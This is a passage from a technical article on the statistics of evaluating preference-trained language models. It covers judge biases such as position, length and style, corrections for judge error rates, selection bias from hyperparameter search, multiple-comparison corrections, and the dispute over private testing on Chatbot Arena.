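Even a second run may be infeasible for the largest models, but a single run can still show that one checkpoint scores higher than another, or that a method can reach a certain score. If other work has measured seed noise in a similar setting, a gap several times larger than that noise is also reasonable evidence about the method. The 18.7-point gap above would meet this standard, but a one-point gap would not under almost any of the standard deviations that Oh and colleagues found.

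In Meng and colleagues' results on Llama-3-Base, SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, with a standard error of 1.41 from the published intervals. If each method's win rate also has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the full standard error is about 3.2 and $z$ falls from 5.3 to 2.4, which is still significant. If the standard deviation is 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, $z$ is only 1.2. Whether SimPO's lead is significant therefore depends on the standard deviation between seeds, which the paper doesn't report.

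Single runs on several starting models can partly make up for the lack of repeated runs with different seeds. Across the four starting models, SimPO led DPO on Arena-Hard by 1.2, 4.7, 6.2 and 7.5 points. Each lead comes from a separate pair of training runs, so the variation among them includes seed noise as well as real differences between the starting models. The average lead is 4.9 points with a standard error of 1.4, and a t-test on the four leads gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is moderate evidence that SimPO would also lead on a similar model that nobody has trained yet. It is weaker evidence than the $z$ of 5.3 on Llama-3-Base suggests, but it applies to the methods and not just to one pair of checkpoints. The test can't separate out any part of the lead that comes from the prompts or the judge, because all four comparisons share them.

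## When the judge's preference is not a difference in quality

Adding prompts and repeating judgments reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, but one writes in bullet points, which raises its win rate with a particular judge by two points. With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so noise would often hide the effect. With 80,500 prompts, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about 1.7 to 2.3 points. The larger sample would show clearly that the judge prefers the checkpoint that uses bullet points, even though the two are equally good.

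A judge can also be very consistent and badly biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on comparisons that people had already labelled. The small open model Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated tests, with a reliability above 0.95. But it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

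A judge's bias can distort the comparison when it concerns a feature that alignment methods change, such as length, formatting or tone. A bias that raises both checkpoints' scores equally does not change the gap between them.

### The order of the responses

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, chose whichever answer came first on 30%, and chose whichever came second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%.

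Many but not all newer judges do better. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts favouring the answer shown first was from 50%. On MT-Bench, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 for GPT-4.1 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. This measure can miss some position bias, because a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others would score zero.

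The order in which a judge sees two responses matters a great deal when they are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of the same science articles, with the summaries cut to similar lengths. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, leaned towards the second summary when the article came last and overwhelmingly towards the first when the article came first. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* also reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

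The size of the bias also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second of two news summaries. Among 908 pairs where its verdicts showed an order effect, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a bias of only 4.1 points for the same model.

Arena-Hard's judge compares every pair in both orders, which largely prevents order bias from favouring either side. But judging both orders makes real differences look smaller. Suppose the judge picks the first response on 30% of prompts regardless of quality. Over both orders, those prompts give every checkpoint a 50% win rate. If two checkpoints win 30% and 33% of the remaining comparisons, their overall win rates are 36.0% and 38.1%, so a three-point gap shrinks to 2.1 points. AlpacaEval 2 randomises the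 order, which has the same effect on average but with more noise.

Different instructions can also make judges more consistent. Zarei and colleagues let judges declare two summaries equal and had them assess each criterion separately before deciding. Together, these changes led to 44% to 65% fewer cases in which a judge's verdict changed when the summaries were swapped.

### Length and what the regression corrects

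Zheng and colleagues also tested whether padding an answer would make a judge prefer it. They took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

Recent studies differ on how much length still affects judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation on MT-Bench between verdicts and differences in length, at most about 0.01 for any of their 21 judges. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a consistent winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The share fell to 57% when they enforced a word limit. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and the open model GPT-OSS-120B as judges, so newer judges can't explain the whole difference. The studies also used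 different tasks and measures. A longer summary may win because it contains more of the article, so the 74% is not a pure measure of bias.

The regression that Dubois and colleagues built for AlpacaEval 2 is meant to separate the effect of length from quality by estimating that effect and removing it. Suppose a model's fitted strength relative to the baseline is −0.5 and the length coefficient is 0.4. On a prompt of average difficulty, a response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a bonus of $0.4 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.30$. This raises its predicted chance of winning from $\text{logistic}(-0.5) \approx 38\%$ to $\text{logistic}(-0.20) \approx 45\%$. At three standard deviations the bonus is still only 0.40, because tanh levels off near 1.

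Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus's win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%. Its responses averaged 1,388 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline model. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. That suggests the corrected score is closer to what people prefer, although the improvement had a p-value of 0.07.

The method assumes that extra length does not itself make a response better. If a checkpoint's longer responses are better because they explain more, removing the effect of length also removes some real quality. The regression also doesn't control for tone or formatting. Without a safeguard, a developer could raise a model's corrected score by cutting short its responses to prompts where it does badly, because the regression would attribute those losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the length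 coefficient, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

Changing only the length instruction can still change a model's length-controlled win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then ran the same checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2 with stricter and looser limits. Its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%. Some of this may be a real loss of quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But the same weights produced the whole six-point range, which is larger than most of the gaps that researchers attribute to a better alignment method.

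The same researchers compared this checkpoint with one they trained using ordinary DPO. Without word limits in the prompts, ordinary DPO led by 3.1 points in raw win rate (25.8% to 22.7%) but trailed by 0.2 points after length control (26.3% to 26.5%). If a paper reported only one of these metrics, either method could appear better, depending on which metric it reported.

### A gap confounded by length

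CPO's results on Mistral-Instruct show the same problem across benchmarks. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and suggested that Arena-Hard might favour longer responses because it has no length penalty.

| Checkpoint | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.3 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| CPO | 22.6 | 28.8 | 23.8 |
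| SimPO | 21.0 | 34.8 | 32.1 |

CPO's 1.6-point lead over SimPO on Arena-Hard is within the sampling error. Even if more prompts of the same kind confirmed the lead, they couldn't show whether it came from better answers, the judge's preference for long ones, or both, because response length would still vary with the method.

CPO leads DPO by 6.3 points on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, it leads by 3.9 points in raw win rate but trails by 3.0 points in length-controlled win rate. Length may therefore account for much of CPO's advantage.

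Length can't explain everything, though. SimPO beats CPO by 6.0 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, even though CPO's longer responses should have helped it there. Longer answers may be more useful on Arena-Hard, whose prompts are more technical. Researchers could test this by having both checkpoints answer at several fixed lengths and comparing them at each length, or by asking people to judge a sample of the responses.

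### Style and substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, investigated what else Arena-Hard's judge rewards. They rewrote its instructions so that it rated each response overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Most of the models they tested were versions of Llama-3-8B with different training.

A model's style score predicted its overall score almost perfectly. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determines the verdict. The judge gives all its ratings together, so it may rate a response's style highly because the response seems good overall.

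Their second experiment is better evidence because they changed the responses directly. They altered the same aspect of every response from their top-scoring model, then ran the benchmark again with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

| Change to the responses | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

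The penalty for sarcasm was about seven times the penalty for a factual error. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the sarcastic rewrite changed the whole response, while the factual change affected a single claim. A more capable judge might also catch more errors. But a developer who cares about accuracy would want a penalty larger than 13% when every response contains an important mistake.

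Feuer and colleagues then checked whether higher Arena-Hard scores came with improvements on tests with known answers. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows scores before and after DPO on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
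|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO raised every Arena-Hard score and lowered every world-knowledge score. The changes in instruction following are smaller than the confidence intervals of about ±3.5 points. Safety improved substantially only for the Magpie model. Preference training isn't mainly meant to add knowledge, and people may value a clearer or friendlier answer, so the Arena-Hard gains could be real improvements for users. But they don't support the broader claim that the models became more truthful or better at following instructions.

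The paper also criticises Arena-Hard's confidence intervals, which it says can be as large as 4% near a 50% win rate. It calls the uncertainty estimates "too conservative", apparently meaning that they understate the uncertainty, although the phrase normally means too wide. When Feuer and colleagues varied parts of the benchmark for one judge, the choice of baseline model and the wording of the judge's instructions had the largest effects. Replacing the carefully filtered prompts with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians barely changed the ranking. The published intervals account for the sampling of prompts but hold the baseline model and instructions fixed, so they leave out the two largest effects.

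Each comparison also fixes the judge, and changing it can reverse a gap of two or three points, as Li and Xu's comparison of SimPO and UIDPO showed. One possible reason is that judges favour their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but they had too little data to establish a bias. Zarei and colleagues found no sign that GPT-OSS-120B favoured its own summaries more than the other judges did. Language models also rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so an alignment method that fits those ratings more closely may do better with a judge that has similar preferences, whether or not people like the results more.

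### Correcting for known error rates

If people have labelled some of the comparisons, researchers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and use that estimate to correct the win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* by adapting a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

Let $\theta$ be the true win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the checkpoint's response to the baseline model's. When people prefer the checkpoint, the judge agrees with probability $q_1$. When people prefer the baseline, it agrees with probability $q_0$. The judge can therefore count a win for the checkpoint in two ways, correctly with probability $\theta q_1$ or wrongly with probability $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$. The observed win rate is on average

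$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Multiplying out gives $p = \theta(q_0+q_1-1) + 1 - q_0$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This works only if $q_0 + q_1$ is greater than 1, meaning that the judge does better than chance.

Lee and colleagues used $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ in their simulations. With these values, a checkpoint with a true win rate of 50% has an average reported win rate of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$. The correction recovers the true rate, $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 50\%$. With this judge, the reported win rate is on average too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

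The corrected interval is wider for two reasons. Dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, here 0.6, magnifies the sampling error, and the error rates are themselves estimates. If people labelled $m_1$ comparisons that the checkpoint won and $m_0$ that it lost, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

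On 805 prompts, the uncorrected win rate of 60% has a 95% interval of ±3.4 points, which excludes the true value of 50%. If the error rates were known exactly, the corrected interval would be ±5.6 points. If they were estimated from 100 labelled wins and 100 labelled losses, it would be ±10.6 points. Even with unlimited new prompts, it would still be ±8.9 points, because the error rates would still be uncertain.

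### How different error rates can reverse a gap

If the judge has the same error rates for both checkpoints, the term $1 - q_0$ cancels, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. In the example above, a true gap of one point would appear as 0.6. These errors make a difference harder to detect, but they can't make the worse checkpoint look better on average.

They can when the error rates differ. Suppose people prefer checkpoint A to the baseline model on 49% of prompts and checkpoint B on 50%. For both checkpoints, $q_1$ is 0.85. For B, $q_0$ is 0.80, but A writes longer answers, which wrongly win a little more often, so its $q_0$ is 0.77. The observed win rates are

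$$p_A = 0.49 \times 0.85 + 0.51 \times 0.23 = 53.4\%$$

$$p_B = 0.50 \times 0.85 + 0.50 \times 0.20 = 52.5\%$$

A trails by one point according to people but leads by 0.9 points according to the judge. A three-percentage-point difference in one error rate is enough to reverse the result. To detect a difference that small with 80% power, researchers would need about 2,900 labelled comparisons per checkpoint in which people preferred the baseline. Few teams publishing on alignment methods could afford that many labels.

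Some evidence suggests that a judge's error rates vary with the models being compared. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate $q_0$ for GPT-4o-mini when it compared Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. The estimate was 0.74 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 with Qwen3-235B. Each estimate comes from only 20 to 30 votes, so its standard error is about 0.1 and the exact values are imprecise. These models also differ from each other much more than two checkpoints trained from the same starting model would. But much smaller differences in error rate would be enough to reverse a one-point gap.

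### Tests of the corrections on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested their correction on six older models, including GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on. They used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the error rates and the other 90% to check the result, and repeated this 100 times.

The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of repetitions. With some other judges, the raw verdicts put models in the wrong order, and the correction brought the ranking closer to the one based on people's votes. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is narrow enough to separate GPT-4 from Alpaca but not two alignment methods one point apart.

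With a weak judge, it can be better to ignore its verdicts and use people's labels alone. In the example with 200 labels, the corrected interval was ±10.6 points, but the win rate among 200 randomly chosen labelled comparisons would have an interval of ±6.9 points. When the true win rate is 50% and $q_0$ and $q_1$ are equal, the correction does better than the labels alone only if both exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition for the correction to do better, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

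Chen and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with several alternatives, including prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI takes the judge's average over all prompts and subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and people's on the labelled sample. If the judge's average is 60% and its verdicts on the labelled sample average ten points higher than people's, the estimate is 50%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict people's preferences poorly.

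They used the three pairs of models described above, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The table gives the average width of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Interval width (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| PPI++ and two similar estimators | 27–30 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. For several combinations of judge and models, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ was only 0.14, so the correction multiplied the error by about seven. In some cases, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate. In the worked example with 805 prompts and 200 labels, PPI++ would give an interval of ±5.8 points, a little narrower than the interval from the labels alone.

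The two papers recommend different estimators because they make different assumptions. PPI requires the labelled comparisons to be representative of the benchmark. Lee and colleagues showed that it becomes biased when people's preferences are split differently in the labelled sample than in the benchmark, as can happen when researchers reuse old labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works after such a change as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but a new alignment method may change those rates by producing longer or differently styled responses. It is therefore safer, when comparing methods, to have people label a random sample of each checkpoint's own responses and apply PPI++.

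Even then, measuring each win rate to within one point would take about 8,000 labels. The narrowest intervals in the comparison rely on about 45 labels and extend about 13.5 points to either side. Reducing that to one point would take roughly 180 times as much data.

### What agreement with people shows

The usual defence of replacing a human judge with a language model is that the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 experts, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. When experts disagreed with GPT-4 and saw its explanation, they found its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

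Newer judges agree with the MT-Bench experts at about the same rate, between 79% and 85% in tests by Norman and colleagues. The researchers argue that these figures make the judges look better than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. That kappa probably overstates the problem. If the two responses each win half the time, 85% agreement gives a kappa of $(0.85-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.70$. Their figure seems to be lower because they excluded ties from the agreement rate but counted them in kappa.

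Judges are also good at recognising large improvements. When Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO, its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. People voting on Chatbot Arena agreed with the judge that the model had improved, moving it from 36th place to 25th.

A one-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is only about eight prompts out of 805. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of prompts disagrees with them on about 120. If 60 of those errors help the checkpoint and 60 hurt it, they cancel and the win rate is correct. If 64 help and 56 hurt, they raise the win rate by one point. The agreement rate is 85% in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether the judge created the gap.

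Zheng and colleagues also found that agreement between the judge and people fell from nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs of models to about 70% for the most similar ones. At 70%, the judge would disagree with people on about 240 of the 805 prompts. If 124 of those disagreements favored one model and 116 favored the other, the win rate would move by about a point. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare each checkpoint with a baseline model, so agreement is probably lowest for checkpoints with win rates near 50%.

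People disagree with each other even more often than GPT-4 disagrees with them. But when many people vote, one person's liking for long answers can offset another's impatience with them, so the average reflects the group's preference. When a benchmark uses only one judge, the same judge's preferences affect every verdict. That judge may be as sensible as any person, but adding prompts only measures its particular preferences more precisely.

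## How selection and reporting turn ties into wins

Even with an unbiased judge, a lead can come from choosing the best of many results. Researchers usually train a method with several learning rates and other settings, evaluate the checkpoints and publish the highest score. If all the checkpoints are equally good, their scores differ only because of noise, so the highest one is on average too high. The way researchers present the scores can also make a small lead look larger.

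### The best of several equal checkpoints

Suppose that $k$ checkpoints have the same true win rate $\mu$, and that independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects each score. The highest score is then on average

$$E[\text{highest score}] = \mu + c_k\,\sigma$$

where $c_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the resulting excess for noise of one percentage point.

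| Checkpoints tried | Average excess, independent noise | Average excess, half of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 points | 0.40 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.15 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |

The last column accounts for the checkpoints sharing the same prompts. A favourable set of prompts raises every score, so it doesn't help one checkpoint beat another. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

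Researchers often try more hyperparameter settings for one method than for another. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues list two values of $\beta$, six reward margins and four learning rates, which allow 48 combinations. For DPO, they list three values of $\beta$ and the same four learning rates, which allow 12. If all combinations were equally good and their scores had independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, SimPO's best score would beat DPO's by 0.6 points on average. If half of the noise variance were shared across combinations, the average lead would be 0.4 points.

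This calculation is only an illustration, because the paper doesn't show that the researchers ran every combination, and the noise between such runs is unknown. The largest search, with 64 combinations, was for SLiC-HF, an older ranking method that never had the highest win rate. A bias of 0.6 points couldn't explain SimPO's leads over DPO of 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate, but it is about as large as some leads that other papers present as progress.

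In practice, some settings are better than others, so a search finds real improvements as well as lucky scores. Suppose the true win rates of 48 settings have a standard deviation of one point, and measurement noise has the same standard deviation. On average, the best score will be 3.2 points above the mean, but the setting with that score will be only 1.6 points better than the mean. Reporting the score therefore overstates the setting's win rate by an average of 1.6 points.

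Selection can also happen within published results. In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) introduced TPO, which learns from three ranked responses per prompt instead of two. They trained four versions from an instruction-tuned Llama-3 model. Three versions differed in which response they used as the middle one, and the fourth controlled for length. Their Arena-Hard win rates were 42.0%, 42.4%, 38.9% and 39.4%, against 40.9% for a single DPO checkpoint. The best version leads DPO by 1.5 points, but the average of the four trails it by 0.2. The paper concludes that TPO outperformed all the other methods in this setting. It attributes the best version's success to its resilience to noisy labels, although the four scores are close enough that chance could explain which came first.

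### Tuning on the test benchmark

The bias is hardest to avoid when researchers choose settings by their scores on the benchmark they later report. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each preference pair its own margin, which is larger when the model already separates the two responses clearly. They call the SimPO version γ-SimPO. A new setting, $\tau$, controls how far the margins may vary. In their plot for Gemma-2-9B, the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores rise until $\tau$ reaches 20 and then fall. They used 20 for their final Gemma checkpoint and reported its scores on the same two benchmarks in their main results.

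Tuning on a benchmark can also produce gains that are real but narrow. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, the source of Arena-Hard's prompts. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefits on other tasks. Testing on more Arena-Hard prompts would have confirmed the gain without showing that it was narrow.

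Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing settings on separate prompts and running the benchmark once, on the chosen checkpoint. A few hundred held-out prompts from the training collection, scored by the same judge, would be enough. Meng and colleagues call their search thorough, but their description doesn't mention a separate set of prompts. For Llama-3-Base, they tried five sampling temperatures with the DPO checkpoint and then used the best one for every method, which, if anything, favoured DPO.

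Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee fair tuning, because the trials may cover a good range for one method and a poor range for another. In Qu and colleagues' results, DPO did almost nine points worse with a different value of $\beta$. Using identical settings for every method isn't necessarily fair either. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) used identical settings in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* to compare a family of losses called BPO with DPO and other variants on dialogue. One BPO loss, BA, had a win rate of 51.0%, while another, SBA, had 57.0%. For a given value of its one setting, SBA is BA divided by a constant, chosen so that SBA's gradients start at the same scale as DPO's. Rescaling a loss acts much like changing the learning rate. If both runs used the same value of that one setting, the six-point gap is due to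 the learning rate suiting one loss better, or to noise.

### Many comparisons, one lucky result

A similar problem arises when researchers test many differences and emphasise the significant ones. If they compare 12 pairs of equally good checkpoints, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$ when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 12 tests a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are correlated.

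Kim and colleagues compared DPO with 12 other losses on dialogue, four of them from the BPO family, and coloured each score by whether it was better or worse than DPO's. SBA had the highest win rate against the dataset's preferred responses, 57.0% compared with 48.5% for DPO. All the win rates are multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 prompts. By Wang's rule of thumb, the 8.5-point gap would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points and a p-value of about 0.015. That is significant for a single planned comparison, but not after correcting for picking the best of 12 losses.

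The researchers then tested the most successful loss from each family on a different task, summarising Reddit posts. SBA won again, by 61.0% to DPO's 47.0%. If there were again 200 prompts, the p-value is about 0.005 even without pairing. Because they had chosen SBA before this test, the correction only has to cover the three comparisons on the new task, and the p-value is below the corrected threshold of 0.017. This is much better evidence than the dialogue result, although it comes from one training run per loss.

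Correcting for many tests makes real differences harder to find. With 12 comparisons, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power grows by about a third. On 805 prompts, with a standard deviation of 50 points, it rises from 4.9 to 6.5 points.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but loses less power. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.003, 0.02 and 0.2, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, but the first two are under Holm. Researchers who compared 20 DPO variants corrected for multiple comparisons, but most papers on new methods report no tests.

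It isn't always obvious how many comparisons to correct for. Sun and colleagues compare γ-SimPO with ten other checkpoints on four starting models and three measures, for a total of 120 comparisons. Correcting for all 120 would be excessive if their only claim were that γ-SimPO beats SimPO. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming the main comparison in advance. That comparison then needs no correction, and the rest can count as exploration.

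### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about selection concerns companies rather than academic papers. Chatbot Arena let model providers test unreleased models under false names. Singh and colleagues argue that a provider who tests many variants this way and publishes only the best will get an inflated score. They collected comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard, all tested in the month before Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

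"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses a simulation to estimate how much a model's Chatbot Arena score rises when its developer tests several variants and reports only the best. The simulated variants had an average score of 1200. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but its body gives about 50 points from testing 20. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of their own Aya-Vision-8B model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

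LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it objects that the simulated gain depends almost entirely on a variance that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena says the true effect is an order of magnitude smaller than claimed. It also distinguishes choosing a variant that is really better, which it considers part of what a benchmark is for, from choosing one that was lucky.

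A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate of how much luck can add to a score. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, an Arena score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would gain about 14 points by luck. For the best of 10 variants to gain 100 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Voting noise is much smaller than that, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

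The effect is larger when there are fewer votes. The confidence intervals for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B are about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equal models would then gain about 22 points by chance. The 17-point gap between the copies is only 1.1 standard errors of the difference, so LMArena is right that it's within the expected noise. But a provider could have published the higher score and gained several places on the leaderboard.

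New votes gradually remove this kind of luck. If the old votes stay in the average, an 11-point excess from 3,000 votes shrinks to about 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones. LMArena announced that it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 votes after its release, if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have fixed prompts, so a checkpoint keeps any advantage it got by luck on those prompts.

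LMArena's defence of choosing the better variant is also weaker when the aim is to compare alignment methods. For someone who wants to use a model, it doesn't matter how many variants the developer tried. But if SimPO's best checkpoint is better than DPO's only because someone tried four times as many settings for SimPO, DPO might have done as well with the same number of tries.

### Conventions that make a lead look larger

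The usual way of presenting scores hides their uncertainty. For example, papers usually put the highest number in bold, whatever its error. On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sun and colleagues report 37.3% for γ-SimPO, in bold, and 36.4% for β-DPO. Their table also includes confidence intervals, which most papers leave out, and these imply that the 0.9-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points. It would be fairer to bold every method that doesn't differ significantly from the best.

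Reporting a small difference as a percentage of the score can make it seem substantial. The same paper reports a rise from 9.2 to 9.3 on MT-Bench as "+1.1%", and the caption calls the scores win rates, although they are average grades from 1 to 10. Because the scores are rounded, the unrounded rise could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2 points. Readers can also easily mistake a percentage change in win rate for a change in percentage points. The paper states that γ-SimPO beats SimPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct by 6.5% and 7.1% on AlpacaEval 2, but the gaps are 1.9 and 2.2 percentage points. The same gain also looks larger as a percentage when the starting score is low. A gain of two points is a 20% improvement on a score of 10%, but only a 3.3% improvement on a score of 60%.

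Some papers take the scores of older methods from earlier publications. Kim and colleagues do this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where BPO's length-controlled win rate is 55.9%. Their table lists two versions of SimPO, at 44.7% and 53.7%, because Meng and colleagues later retrained it on better preference labels. BPO used the newer data too, so only the second version allows a comparison of methods, and BPO leads it by 2.2 points. Most of BPO's 11.2-point lead over the first version comes from the data. Kim and colleagues explain this in the text, but a reader who looks only at the table could easily miss it.

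Retraining a rival method avoids the mismatch but may produce a weaker checkpoint. Sun and colleagues report an Arena-Hard win rate of 31.5% for SimPO on this starting model, while the figure that Kim and colleagues copied is 36.5%. Both groups used UltraFeedback prompts, labels from the same reward model and GPT-4 Turbo as judge. γ-SimPO's lead would fall from 5.8 points to 0.8 if it were measured against the copied figure. Reporting both numbers helps because a large difference suggests that something went wrong in one of the evaluations.

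Saeidi and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks on the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released, so the same judge graded every method. But they copied the older methods' scores for GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and MMLU, which tests knowledge. TPO's lead of about 23 points over DPO on GSM8K therefore comes from comparing two separate evaluations.

The same paper states in a heading that TPO and its length-controlled version "significantly outperform" existing methods, but it doesn't report a test. A test is hardly necessary for some of the results. When the researchers trained every method themselves on 5,000 examples, TPO scored 51.9% on GSM8K and DPO scored 32.9%. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of that gap is at most 2 points. But the heading also covers the Arena-Hard scores of the instruction-tuned models, where two of the four versions scored below DPO.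 If researchers call all their results significant, readers can't tell which ones are.

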